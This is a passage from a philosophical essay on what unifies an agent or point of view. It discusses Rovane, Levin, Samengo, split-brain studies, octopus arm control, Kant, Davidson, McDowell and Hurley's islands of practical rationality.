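The woman choosing a flat has inconsistent preferences, but she presumably wants to sort them out. The philosopher Carol Rovane bases her account of persons on this kind of commitment. In *The Bounds of Agency*, she holds that a person exists where there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within a point of view. Achieving that unity means resolving conflicts among one's beliefs, accepting what they imply, ranking one's options consistently, and doing what seems best given everything one thinks.

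This account handles the cases that were problems for consistency. The woman is one agent because she is committed to resolving the cycle, even if she never manages to. Three friends who disagree about the flats don't have to resolve their disagreement unless they plan to live together.

Rovane argues that a commitment is more than a desire to have better desires, because what a person is committed to depends on what all of her attitudes imply. Rovane herself has never wanted to go to a political rally, but has sometimes wished that she did want to and that this desire would get her there. Although this looks like a failure to live up to a commitment, she also dislikes crowds and thinks there are other worthwhile kinds of political activity. Given all of these attitudes, she concludes that she ought not to go, and that if she still has the wish, she should criticise the wish.

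On this view, an agent comes into existence through effort. Rovane thinks human beings start out as what Frankfurt called wantons, moved by whatever desire is strongest, and become rational agents by taking on projects that require unity. For example, someone who agrees to give a talk next January has to remember the plan in January and still treat having agreed as a reason to give the talk. Because projects differ in scope, one agent need not correspond to one human body. In *Why do individuals matter?*, Rovane (2006) cites Jekyll and Hyde as a fictional case of two persons in one human being, and thinks several human beings could also form one person.

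This commitment seems to require self-awareness. Rovane (2004), in *Rationality and persons*, credits persons with "full reflective rationality". An agent can work out what would be best given everything it thinks only if it treats certain thoughts as its own, and it counts as committed only if it is ready to criticise itself for falling short. A tiger probably can't do this. But Rovane is describing agents who can deliberate, argue and answer for what they do, and it does not follow that only such agents have a point of view.

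Hurley's argument is also a challenge to Rovane's account. Rovane holds that an agent is just thoughts and actions that stand in the right relations, and that the thoughts themselves must include some recognition of which others they belong with. But this recognition seems to be more content. Twin sisters with exactly the same preferences could each think "these preferences belong together," and we still couldn't tell from that which preferences belonged to which sister.

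Rovane can answer that the thoughts also have to respond to one another. When one twin learns that the garden floods, her ranking of the flats changes, but her sister's stays the same until somebody tells her. This answer seems right. But it implies that thoughts belong to one agent because they respond to one another, and an animal's wants and perceptions could do this without the animal recognising them as its own.

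A less demanding test might therefore count the tiger as one agent. Suppose it is hungry and sees a rival standing over a carcass. It cannot advance and retreat at the same time, so either its hunger or its fear has to win before it acts. Two tigers would not have this problem, because one could advance while the other retreated. Perhaps wants belong to one agent if conflicts between them have to be settled before it can act. By this test, the circling rat is one agent and the ants are two, and none of them needs to be consistent or self-aware.

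The test has exceptions. Runners in a three-legged race have to agree on a direction, but they are still two people, and each can wave or shout without consulting the other. Jekyll and Hyde share a body, so they have to take turns, yet Rovane counts them as two. The test may work best for animals whose wants all compete for one set of limbs and that have no long-term projects that could divide them into separate agents.

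### Levin on the reach of a self's goals

The biologist Michael Levin's definition of a self applies to much simpler things than tigers. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he places a self's boundary at the edge of the region of space and time in which it can measure events, model them and try to affect them. This region is tiny and covers only a short time for a bacterium swimming towards sugar, while for a person who plants an oak for her grandchildren it extends beyond her lifetime. A self can be larger or smaller on this definition, and it need not know that it is a self.

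Levin applies the idea to cancer. Neighbouring cells in a body exchange electrical and chemical signals through channels called gap junctions. Together they can pursue goals that no single cell could, such as building an organ of the right size and then stopping. If a cell loses contact with its neighbours, its goals may shrink to those of a single-celled organism, which feeds, divides and moves to wherever conditions are good. The rest of the body is then just part of its surroundings. In Levin's view, a cancer cell has a smaller self than a healthy cell but need not be more selfish.

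Experiments on tadpoles give this some support. Levin and a colleague gave frog embryos human genes that cause tumours, and found that fewer tumours formed if they also added ion channels that kept the voltage across the cells' membranes close to normal. The cancer-causing genes were still there, so the cells' electrical state affected their behaviour. This is good evidence that electrical signals help control tumours, but weaker evidence that cells have goals, because someone could describe it entirely in terms of voltages and cell division.

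The definition measures how far a self's goals reach, but it provides no way to count selves. Two tigers that hunt in the same valley could have goals with almost the same reach. Levin can separate them by pointing out that the cells of one tiger do not exchange signals with the cells of the other. But then the connections between cells, not the goals, mark the boundary, as Hurley's causal loop did.

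On this account, selves can also contain other selves. A tiger's liver cells would have small goals, while the tiger has larger ones. That is not absurd, but it makes selves very common. If a liver cell is a self, we cannot infer that the hunt matters to the tiger in a way that nothing matters to the cell just because the tiger is a self too.

### Do goals depend on the observer?

A sceptic could say that cells have the goal of building an organ only because biologists choose to describe them that way. Samengo (2017) makes a general argument of this kind in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. When a system pursues a goal, many starting points lead to the same result. In a football match, for example, the ball may start almost anywhere and end up in the net. Samengo argues that whether a system behaves like this depends on where an observer draws its borders.

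The main example is a gas in a box with two chambers. A demon, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined, controls a small door between them. It lets molecules pass only from right to left, and it remembers where each one started. Eventually all the gas is on the left.

Suppose there are ten molecules and we track only which chamber each one is in. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements at the start and only one at the end, with every molecule on the left. Entropy, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities (if all are equally likely), so the entropy of the gas falls from 10 bits to 0. The gas behaves as if its goal were to be on the left.

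If the border includes the demon, the goal disappears. The demon's memory starts out blank and ends up with one of 1,024 possible records of where the molecules were. The gas and the demon together therefore have 1,024 possible states at both the start and the end, so the entropy stays at 10 bits. Samengo thinks living things are similar. Plants seem to aim at growth because we count what grows each spring as the plant and leave out the dirt on the ground in autumn.

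This is a serious problem for any account on which reaching the same end from many starting points is enough for having a goal. It is less of a problem for Hurley's account, because the gas does not meet her requirements. The gas has no perceptions that could combine with its supposed want, and it would not try another way through if someone jammed the door, whereas a tiger goes round when its path is blocked. Although we can leave the tiger's surroundings out of our description, no change of description would make the gas find a detour.

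Still, observers decide which wants and perceptions to attribute to the tiger. Kim Sterelny raises a related objection to Hurley in *Charting control-space*. He agrees that there is a range of cases between intentional agents and creatures of mere habit, but doubts that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is the right way to describe them. If it isn't, there may be no good answer to how many agents there are in the case of some animals.

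The best reply is that observers choose how to describe a system, but how well their description works depends on the system itself. Samengo accepts a version of this. If the demon stopped work at weekends, anyone who thought that the gas wanted to be on the left would make bad predictions on those days. Similarly, someone who treated the tiger's front and back halves as separate agents would predict its movements badly. Hurley adds that how an interpretation fits an animal's behaviour is still a matter of fact. We also interpret other people, and we seldom infer from this that they have no aims of their own.

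This reply does not show that there is always exactly one best border. The tiger may be equally predictable whether or not we count its gut bacteria as part of it. But we can be unsure whether to include the bacteria without being unsure whether there is one hunter or two.

Also, not every goal can depend on an observer. Samengo says that observing goal-directed behaviour is itself goal-directed, since brains attribute goals in order to make useful predictions. If nothing had a goal until somebody attributed one to it, the first observer could not have had the goal of predicting anything. Samengo also calls the self an agent that is both observer and observed, so perhaps the first observer attributed goals to itself, which would make self-representation necessary for having goals at all. But to attribute goals to itself, it would already have to be trying to predict something.

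## Split brains, octopuses and other divided cases

A tiger stalking a deer is clearly one hunter. It is harder to count points of view when a surgeon has cut the main connection between the halves of a person's brain, or when an animal's arms can act without its brain. In such cases, three kinds of unity normally found together may not all be present.

A pianist playing from a score has all three. She sees the notes on the page and hears the notes she plays, and she has these experiences together, which is unity of experience. What she reads guides both hands, and if both need the same key, only one plays it, which is unity of control. Whichever hand slips, she thinks, "I got that wrong." She has one conception of herself, which covers everything she does.

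Only the last of these, thinking of oneself as one subject, is a form of self-awareness, and it is a demanding one. If it can persist when the others fail, then it is not what makes one's experiences and actions belong together.

### What the surgery divides

Surgeons perform split-brain operations to relieve severe epilepsy that drugs do not control. They cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. In some patients they have also cut smaller connections, but they leave the structures deep in the brain intact.

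Patients seemed surprisingly normal afterwards. According to *A little history goes a long way*, this made the brain researcher Roger Sperry wonder what the corpus callosum was for. He began with cats and monkeys. He and his colleagues cut the corpus callosum and also the crossing of the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side. They could then train an animal with one eye covered and test it with the other.

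With human patients, Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga could rely on the brain's normal wiring. The right hemisphere receives signals from the left half of the visual field and controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives signals from the right half and controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. If a patient is looking at a dot, an experimenter can briefly flash a picture to one side of it, and the signals will go to only one hemisphere.

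Split-brain patients could name pictures shown on their right. When a picture appeared on their left, they often said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the matching object with their left hand. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers who disagree about what these results mean, describes a patient called Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on his left, he drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but could not explain why. Touch gives similar results. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports an example from the psychologist Michael Miller. A patient holding a comb in the left hand with closed eyes cannot say what it is, but will run it through their hair if told to use it.

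In the experiment, the word could guide Joe's left hand but not his speech, so unity of control failed, at least in the laboratory. Whether unity of experience failed too is harder to say. Saying that his right hemisphere saw the word and his left hemisphere did not already assumes two perceivers.

Another experiment with Joe shows why. The experimenters flashed a digit on his left and had him guess it aloud. After each guess, he pointed up or down with his left hand to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he reached the right answer. De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe might have known the digit all along but had trouble finding the word for it. In that case the guesses helped him find the word, even though the exchange looks like two people playing a guessing game.

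### Patients who could answer with either hand

*Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged the classic picture with tests of two patients, DDC and DDV, whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. The patients took part in five experiments many years after their operations (Jarrett, 2017, *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks*). They had to detect, locate, match or name things such as dots, shapes and pictures on either side of a screen. They answered in speech or with the left or right hand, while an eye-tracker checked where they were looking.

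On the classic account, the patients should have done well with the left hand when something appeared on the left, and badly with the right hand or in speech. None of the tasks produced this pattern. Accuracy often depended on which side of the screen the picture was on, but not on how the patients answered. The same was true when they were confident of their answers, and the researchers took confidence as a sign of conscious perception. But the patients could not tell whether two shapes on opposite sides were the same. The researchers concluded that the surgery had divided perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

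The patients' own reports agreed. In *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*, the science blogger Neuroskeptic quotes the researchers' summary that both patients said they saw their whole visual field, felt and controlled their whole body, and had noticed no change in the unity of their consciousness.

A later experiment shows why DDC's sense that nothing had changed is weak evidence that nothing had. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, showed him two shapes at once and asked whether they were the same and how sure he was. When both shapes were on one side, he did better than chance and was highly confident on 21% of trials. When they were on opposite sides, he did no better than chance but was highly confident on 52% of trials, and he remarked that these trials were much easier. It apparently seemed to him, wrongly, that he had a single field of view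 in which he could compare any two things.

The researchers then gave DDC a task that forced him to deal with the shapes one at a time. He saw a square or a circle and, after a pause, a question mark or an X. He had to say which shape he had seen if a question mark appeared, and just answer "X" if an X appeared. He was right on 80.8% of trials when the two items were on opposite sides, and on 74.2% when they were on the same side. On the question-mark trials, the only ones that required him to remember the shape, the figures were 68.7% and 58.7%. Pinto and colleagues suggest that healthy people combine the two halves of the visual field automatically, through the corpus callosum. On this view, DDC has lost the automatic route but can still combine information deliberately, as one conscious mind.

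### How information might get across

Others think there are two minds and information passes between them. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes several ways this could work. Connections deep in the brain might carry rough information about where things are. Each hemisphere may also be able to steer the arm on its own side well enough to point, in which case no information has to cross. The hemispheres might also use cross-cueing, in which one starts a movement, such as a slight twitch of the face, that gives the other a clue.

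The best example of cross-cueing comes from a patient called LB. When experimenters flashed a number from 2 to 9 on his left, he could name it, but he took longer for larger numbers. LB explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

Pinto and colleagues object that a cue can probably carry no more than one bit of information, which is enough to choose between two options. LB had eight options, which require three bits (2³ = 8). He could still choose among them with a single cue because its timing was informative. For example, a cue that came as he reached "six" meant six. This method takes time, so slow answers would be a sign of it. Volz and colleagues complain that *Split brain* did not report how long the patients took to answer aloud.

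DDC's deliberate comparisons are open to the same doubt. On the question-mark trials, the only information about the shape that had to pass between the hemispheres was whether it was a square or a circle, and he had unlimited time to answer. Pinto and colleagues reply that a patient would notice such a strategy, and that the patients they have tested have never mentioned one. LB did notice his, but a patient who has relied on slight cues for decades might no longer notice them.

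### New patients with complete and partial cuts

Researchers in Germany have recently tested patients much sooner after surgery. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut between six months and three years earlier with a man they call BT. BT's surgeon had stopped early because of a problem with a blood vessel, leaving about a centimetre of the corpus callosum at the back.

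In one test, an experimenter touched one of the blindfolded patient's fingers. The patient then had to indicate the same place, either on that hand or on the other one. In another test, the patient had to name objects by touch. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Patient | Cut | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Naming, right hand | Naming, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
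| TJ | complete | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | complete | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| NR | complete | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

TJ's results are the most striking. She said she felt nothing in her left hand, so the experimenters stopped the naming test for that hand after one object. Yet she could locate touches on her left hand perfectly, as long as she answered with the same hand. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks, she could not even arrange four blocks into a square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her vision. With her left hand, she quickly made most of the patterns.

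NR's results are less clear. He correctly named the object in his left hand in three of five trials. The researchers count this as no better than guessing, because someone guessing among five known objects would do that well about 6% of the time. But guessing would succeed less often if he did not know which objects to expect, and five trials are too few to settle much. He could also copy the patterns with either hand.

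At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's March 2026 session *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, Miller reported that some of the new patients had also done an eye-tracked version of the 2017 tasks and showed no sign of unified control. This makes it unlikely that the classic results were just a product of loose testing.

The two groups of patients may differ because DDC and DDV had decades to adapt. Downey argues that split-brain patients learn to cross-cue, and that this skill actually unifies their consciousness. This develops Hurley's suggestion that signals outside the brain could unite a mind as well as nerve fibres do. If Downey is right, a patient could have two streams of experience soon after surgery and one stream years later. But the two groups are small and differ in other ways, so comparing them is a poor substitute for following the same patients over time.

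Shared surroundings can make the two hemispheres behave more alike. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts. Activity in the two hemispheres was more synchronised while the patients watched a film than while they rested. This doesn't show that the hemispheres share one stream of experience, because two strangers watching the same film might also show synchronised activity.

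The researchers had expected BT to transfer only visual information, because the fibres he has left mostly connect visual areas, but he showed no sign of disconnection on any test. A related study by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that his hemispheres were still as well coordinated as those of healthy people. His brain may have reorganised itself in the six years since his operation. Some earlier patients with similar fibres left, tested within months of surgery, could transfer only some kinds of information.

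The neuroscientist Christof Koch connects these results with integrated information theory, which identifies a conscious mind with a system whose parts, as a whole, affect one another more strongly than the parts of any overlapping system do. The theory predicts that as a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, at some point severing a few more fibres will suddenly turn one mind into two. Koch thinks that BT still has one mind. BT's test results are consistent with this, but they do not show that the division is sudden. Some patients transferred only certain kinds of information, which suggests that unity of control comes in degrees. If Koch is right that a mind divides all at once, unity of experience does not come in degrees.

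### Schechter on two thinkers and one person

TJ blamed her vision when her right hand failed, and Joe could not explain his drawing of a hat, but neither said that somebody else was involved. In her 2018 book *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient is nevertheless made up of two conscious beings, though only one person. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that she claims this for at least some patients.

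Schechter calls the two thinkers L and R, after the left and right hemispheres, and L normally does the talking. In a post about the book, also called *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, she observes that L uses "I" for whatever either of them has done. L may say "I didn't mean to do that" or "I must have done it unconsciously", but never "She did it."

According to Schechter, neither thinker in a split-brain patient can tell itself apart from the other. They have the same body and go to the same places. De Haan and colleagues report that each hemisphere is about equally good at recognising the patient's own face in a photograph, so if there are two thinkers, both recognise the same face as "me". Each therefore identifies with the whole patient, and Schechter holds that by doing this they make themselves one person.

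If Schechter is right, L takes another thinker's actions for its own. Ernst Mach did the reverse when he saw his own reflection on a bus and took it for another man. L's claim "I drew the hat" is false if "I" refers only to L, but true if it refers to the whole patient. Schechter's view seems to need the second reading.

One might doubt that failing to notice a difference can turn two thinkers into one person. Two novelists who each wrongly believed that they had written every chapter of a book would still be two people. But unlike the novelists, L and R cannot find out the truth and go their separate ways, and their shared idea of themselves affects how they live. For example, if either makes a promise that both know about, both will take themselves to have made it. Rovane also allows the boundaries of persons to depend on how thinkers relate to their own thoughts, although she requires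 thinkers to be committed to rational unity, not just unable to tell themselves apart.

On Schechter's account, self-consciousness unites the patient as a person but does not unite her experiences. L and R both use "I" to mean the same human being, yet what L sees and what R sees belong to separate sets of experiences. This would be a real example of what Hurley's "more content" argument predicts, since adding a thought about oneself to each set does not join them. Strictly speaking, the patient would have two very similar conceptions of herself rather than one.

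### The case for a single subject

Pinto, de Haan and Lamme argue in *The Split-Brain Phenomenon Revisited* (2017) that a split-brain patient is one conscious agent who experiences two streams of information without combining them. De Haan and colleagues compare this to one person watching a film whose sound is out of step with the picture.

This reply is strong because healthy people also fail to combine some of their experiences. When someone tracks several moving objects on both sides of a screen, each hemisphere independently follows the objects on the opposite side, yet the person has the impression of seeing them all. People who glimpse a display also seem to see more of it than they can report. So if a patient cannot compare two shapes, or cannot name one of them, that does not show that someone else saw the shape. The surgery may just widen the gap between what people experience and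 what they can report.

This explains DDC's results well, but TJ's are harder to explain. She said she felt nothing in her left hand, which goes beyond failing to name the object it held. A defender could insist that she felt the object but could not report it, even to herself. But if a patient can have an experience while sincerely denying it, it is hard to see what a patient could say or do that would count as evidence for two subjects.

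Volz and colleagues offer two further findings as evidence for two streams of consciousness. In one experiment, split-brain patients could remember two sequences of visual patterns at once, one on each side, which healthy people could not do. In another, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was spread across both sides, while healthy people were no faster. Both findings are good evidence that the two hemispheres can work in parallel. But the one-subject view is also compatible with two streams, so we cannot tell from these findings how many subjects there are.

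De Haan and colleagues suggest a better test. A patient would freely choose one of four things to imagine, and a brain scan would show each hemisphere's choice separately. Two independent agents with no shared preferences would agree on about a quarter of the trials. If the hemispheres often disagreed, it would be hard to maintain that only one agent was choosing. Constant agreement would be less decisive, because two agents with the same past might have the same favourites. The review acknowledges that the evidence does not yet settle the matter. It also treats as serious possibilities that the number of subjects is not a whole number, or that two subjects share some of their experiences.

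Whichever side is right, the patients' idea of themselves as one person does not seem to unite them. TJ went on saying "I" but still could not name what was in her left hand. DDC was confident that he could compare the shapes but could not, so if he is a single subject, something other than his idea of himself as one person must make him one. But all the patients are self-aware, so they do not show that unity can exist without any self-awareness.

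In a hemispherotomy, a more drastic operation than split-brain surgery, surgeons disconnect one hemisphere's cortex from the body and the other hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* reports that the isolated cortex shows sleep-like activity even when the patient is awake. It might still support some experience, and nobody knows how to find out. But it cannot sense its surroundings or act on them, so there is no evidence that it has an organised point of view. After split-brain surgery, each hemisphere can still sense and act, which may be what makes the right hemisphere a plausible second subject.

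### Losing the sense of one's body

TJ said she could not feel one hand. Ian Waterman, whose case Hurley discussed, had an illness at 19 that left him with no sense of touch, or of where his limbs were, from the neck down. His muscles still worked and he could still feel pain and temperature, but at first he could not control his movements at all. Over many months he learned to sit, stand and walk by watching his body and thinking about each movement. If the lights went out while he was standing, he could fall.

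Waterman's experience seems to have stayed unified. He still saw and heard things from one place, and he never stopped thinking of his body as his own. But his control over his movements broke down, because he could no longer tell where an arm was when he wanted to move it. So a person can apparently have unified experience with much less bodily self-awareness than most people have.

But Waterman did not lose all awareness of his body. He could see it and feel pain in it, and he still had normal feeling in his head. He also came to think about his movements far more than other people do. In effect, he replaced a thin kind of self-awareness with a thicker kind, so we can't infer from his case how an animal with neither would manage.

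### How many points of view an octopus has

An octopus is a better test of that, because its brain seems to lack a detailed map of its body. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* describes experiments in which researchers stimulated the highest movement centres in octopus brains. Several arms made the same movement at once, and the researchers could not make one particular arm move by itself. Stimulating different spots could also produce the same movement. The brain therefore seems to represent types of action, such as reaching, and to send the same command to several arms.

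An octopus's arms control many details of their own movement. According to *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, an arm separated from the brain can still reach, probe, grip with its suckers and pull away from harm. Its movements closely resemble those of an arm on a living animal. To reach for something, an octopus sends a bend travelling along its arm. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* reports that an amputated arm also produces this travelling bend after its nerve cord is briefly stimulated with electricity. The brain therefore has only three or four quantities to control when the animal reaches. Two set the direction in which the base of the arm points, one moves the bend along, and another may lengthen and straighten the arm.

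Severed arms even seem to have preferences. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes an experiment in which isolated arms accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in quinine, which is bitter and noxious. If this counts as finding the quinine unpleasant, one octopus might have nine points of view, one in the brain and one in each arm. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* takes seriously the idea that an arm could have its own experiences.

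*Designing Brains for Pain* rejects this reading. It treats the arm's response as a reflex, like a person's leg withdrawing from something sharp, which needs only the spinal cord. In an intact octopus, the brain also regulates the response. Octopuses stopped rejecting objects when researchers removed the upper part of the brain and left the lower part, but they could still reject objects when researchers spared one region of the upper part, the inferior frontal system. So the lower brain seems to hold the reflex back, while the inferior frontal system promotes it.

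Given Hurley's distinction between reflexes and actions, we would need evidence that an octopus arm responds differently to a sardine depending on what the arm needs or has learned to show that it acts for its own reasons. The experiments on isolated arms do not provide this evidence.

Arms also seem to lack needs of their own. In a living octopus, an arm that catches a crab brings it to the animal's one mouth, and if the hunt fails, the whole octopus goes hungry. The eyes send their signals to the brain, so visual information reaches the arms through it. These are reasons to think the octopus has one centre relative to which a crab is near or far, and good or bad.

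*How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* describes an experiment in which octopuses searched for items hidden inside a dome. They often put three, four or five arms inside at the same time and used the others to hold on to the outside. This division of work suggests central coordination but doesn't prove it, because several agents can also divide up a task, as ants do. The researchers also think that the arms may control their sweeping movements without much help from the brain.

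A moderate view is that an octopus has one point of view, but that its brain receives little detail about what each arm is doing. Similarly, a person walking downstairs while talking chooses where to go but not how far to bend each knee. On this view, the octopus has unified control over what it does, though not over every detail of how it does it. It has this control without a point-for-point map of its own body, which is one of the simplest forms of self-representation. It might still represent its body in some other way, for instance by keeping track of which actions are possible. It is much harder to tell whether its experience, if it has any, is unified, because an octopus cannot report what it feels.

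## The argument that thought requires self-consciousness

On Immanuel Kant's view, a creature can think about a crab only if it can recognise its perceptions of the crab as its own. Seeing the crab, wanting it and catching it are not enough. A follower of Kant could therefore accept that an octopus may coordinate eight arms without a detailed map of its own body, and still deny that the octopus thinks about anything.

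### Kant's argument and his letter to Herz

Kant's argument comes from the *Critique of Pure Reason*. In simplified form, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To think about an object, a person has to combine several representations and take them to be of the same thing.
2. The senses supply the representations but do not combine them in this way, so the thinker has to do it.
3. She can do it only if she could recognise each representation as hers, by attaching "I think" to it.
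4. So her representations are thoughts about objects, for her, only if she could be aware of them as hers.

The argument requires only that a thinker *could* attach "I think" to each of her thoughts. A woman watching a kettle need not be thinking about herself, as long as she could do so if someone asked how she knew it had boiled. Kant wrote that a representation to which a thinker could never attach "I think" would be nothing to her.

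An example from Kant's *Prolegomena* shows what kind of combining he meant. Someone may notice that whenever the sun shines on a stone, the stone gets warm. If she judges that the sun *warms* the stone, she goes further and makes a claim about the sun and the stone that she thinks everyone should accept. A lizard might expect warmth from a sunlit stone from the association alone, and lie down on it without making any claim that the sun warms it.

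Kant considered a mind like the lizard's in a letter of 26 May 1789 to his former student Marcus Herz. He wrote that if he could not unite his sensory representations in one self-consciousness, they would be of no use to him as a knowing being. But if he imagined himself as an animal, association could still connect them, and they could still influence his feelings and desires, although he would be unaware of his own existence. He added that this might be so even if he were conscious of each representation singly. He would not know anything through them, including what state he was in.

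On this account, the smell of deer could still arouse a tiger's hunger and draw it forward, and the tiger might even be conscious of the smell. So when Kant says that a representation would be "nothing to me", he seems to mean that it would be nothing to him as a knower, though it could still attract or repel him. But the letter is a thought experiment about Kant himself, and he supposes only for the sake of argument that each representation is conscious.

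*Kant on Animal Consciousness* argues that Kant could consistently have gone further and granted animals a felt point of view on the objective world. On this reading, he most wanted to deny that animals can take attitudes towards their own representations and so ascribe them to themselves. This reading is hard to reconcile with the letter, in which an animal's representations are not united as representations of one object. But on both readings, an animal can have feelings and desires without being aware of itself.

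It is also unclear why combining representations should require the ability to recognise them as one's own. An animal could combine "the pond is to the left" with "running straight ahead" just by being in both states. Kant could reply that this is not yet a judgement about an object. That seems right, but the more he requires of "thought", the less we can infer from his conclusion about creatures that perceive and want things without thinking in that sense.

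### Davidson on belief and McDowell on the world

The American philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion without relying on Kant's theory of how representations combine. In *Rational Animals*, he argued that nothing can have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. His main reason was that a believer must be capable of surprise. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, and not just startled, he has to notice that what he believed was false, which requires a belief about one of his own beliefs. Davidson also thought that only creatures with language could have the concept of belief, so he concluded that other animals have no beliefs.

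An animal can respond to a failed expectation in a simpler way. A tiger that pounces on a clump of grass and finds no deer may stop and look around. Its brain has registered a difference between what it predicted and what it sensed, as it does when the tiger turns its head and the scene moves unexpectedly. The brain can make this comparison without representing the prediction as a belief, or as the tiger's. Davidson could say that the tiger is only startled, but then he needs some other reason to think that everything with beliefs is capable of more than being startled.

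Hurley separates two abilities. The first is to grasp that, given what one perceives, some action is a bad way to get what one wants. The second is the further ability to grasp that one's perceptions might be misleading. A rat that stops pressing a lever once it no longer brings food has the first ability, but its behavior doesn't show that it has the second.

John McDowell drew the line between humans and other animals somewhat differently in *Mind and World* (1994). He accepted that animals are sensitive to their environment and can feel pain and fear. But he argued that because immediate biological needs shape an animal's life, its environment consists of problems and opportunities. Humans experience a world that exists independently of their needs, and they can step back and ask whether things are as they look. In McDowell's view, experience of an objective world and awareness of oneself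 as a subject each require the other.

A problem or opportunity is always a problem or opportunity *for* someone. A pool is an opportunity for a thirsty tiger and may be an obstacle for one chasing a deer. Even if McDowell is right that the tiger cannot think of the pool as something that would be there whether or not any tiger ever needed it, the tiger could still perceive and value the pool from one centre.

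### Does rationality change the whole mind?

The philosopher Matthew Boyle prefers a "transformative" view of rationality, on which rationality also changes how people perceive and act. He contrasts it with an "additive" view, on which people share a basic point of view with other animals and have self-conscious thought as an extra. Ward (2025), in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, compares the additive view to chocolate frosting on a plain cupcake and the transformative view to chocolate baked into the cake.

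A fielder can catch a ball without calculating where it will land. If she runs so that the ball seems to cross her visual field at a constant rate, she will get there in time. A dog chasing a frisbee could use a similar rule. Hubert Dreyfus thought that humans share skills of this kind with animals and infants, and that rational thought is built on top of them. McDowell replied that an adult's skills already involve her ability to give reasons. Ward sides with McDowell, because if perception were separate from rational thought, it would be hard to explain how what a person sees can give her a good reason to believe or do something.

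If the transformative view is correct, we can't find out what a tiger's mind is like by taking a human mind and subtracting the thought "I". But we also can't infer that a tiger needs self-consciousness to perceive a deer from the fact that a human does, since the tiger may perceive the deer in another way. The more thoroughly self-consciousness transforms human perception, the less we can learn from humans about creatures that lack it.

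The view may also imply, implausibly, that physiology cannot completely explain how humans walk or breathe. In *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of 'Creeping Rationalism'*, Hegarty (2025) notes that some of its defenders count a capacity as rational if it makes sense to ask "Why?" about some of its uses. One can ask why a man is walking over there or holding his breath, so walking and breathing would be rational capacities. These philosophers also think natural science cannot completely explain rational capacities. Hegarty argues that the most promising ways of avoiding this implication about walking and breathing are either circular or inconsistent with the rest of the theory.

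In *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, Marcus defends a transformative view with an argument about inference. A father finds money missing from his wallet, rules out every other believable explanation, and concludes that his son is stealing again. If he had never put the relevant beliefs together, for example because he was distracted or deceiving himself, he could not have reached this conclusion. Marcus argues that to think premises together is to attribute them to the same self, so this kind of reasoning requires thinking of oneself as oneself.

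Marcus rejects Tyler Burge's simpler account, on which two beliefs belong to one mind because that mind is disposed to respond to both with a certain immediacy. Marcus thinks people have these dispositions because they are conscious of the beliefs as theirs. But part of Marcus's own case seems to count against this. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers but still will not draw the conclusion. Marcus infers that adding judgements can never produce an inference. If so, the judgement "these beliefs are both mine" would not help the tortoise either. Marcus must therefore mean a kind of consciousness that is not a further judgement, but it is hard to see how someone could attribute a belief to herself without judging anything.

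Even if Marcus is right, the argument does not apply to the tiger. It concerns creatures that see what else must be true, given what they already believe. Marcus says that it is not about the sort of cleverness that makes border collies better than basset hounds at getting themselves out of trouble.

### Hurley's islands of practical rationality

Hurley thinks philosophers have made reasons look more intellectual than they are by concentrating on reasons for belief. If we start from reasons for action, an animal can have reasons of its own without being able to think of them as its own. Someone with full conceptual abilities can apply a pattern of reasoning from one subject to any other, while an animal may be able to use the pattern only in a particular context. Hurley calls such contexts "islands of practical rationality" and suggests that language connects them in humans.

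Sheba, the chimpanzee who got whichever dish she did not point at, may have been on such an island, since she chose well between numerals but not between dishes of sweets. Hurley thinks the numerals let Sheba act on a reason that she could not use when she was looking at food. A Kantian might say that Sheba never really grasped the rule, since she could not apply it to the sweets. But she pointed at the smaller numeral because of what it would get her, which is hard to explain if she had no reason to.

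Another experiment tested whether chimpanzees could match relations between objects. A chimp that saw two matching objects had to choose another matching pair, and one that saw two different objects had to choose another pair that differed. David Premack's chimps learned to do this only after dogged training. Boysen's group first taught chimps to use a heart-shaped token for "same" and a diagonal one for "different". When these chimps moved on to the pair task, they immediately did better than chance. Here too, symbols seem to have made a new kind of response possible.

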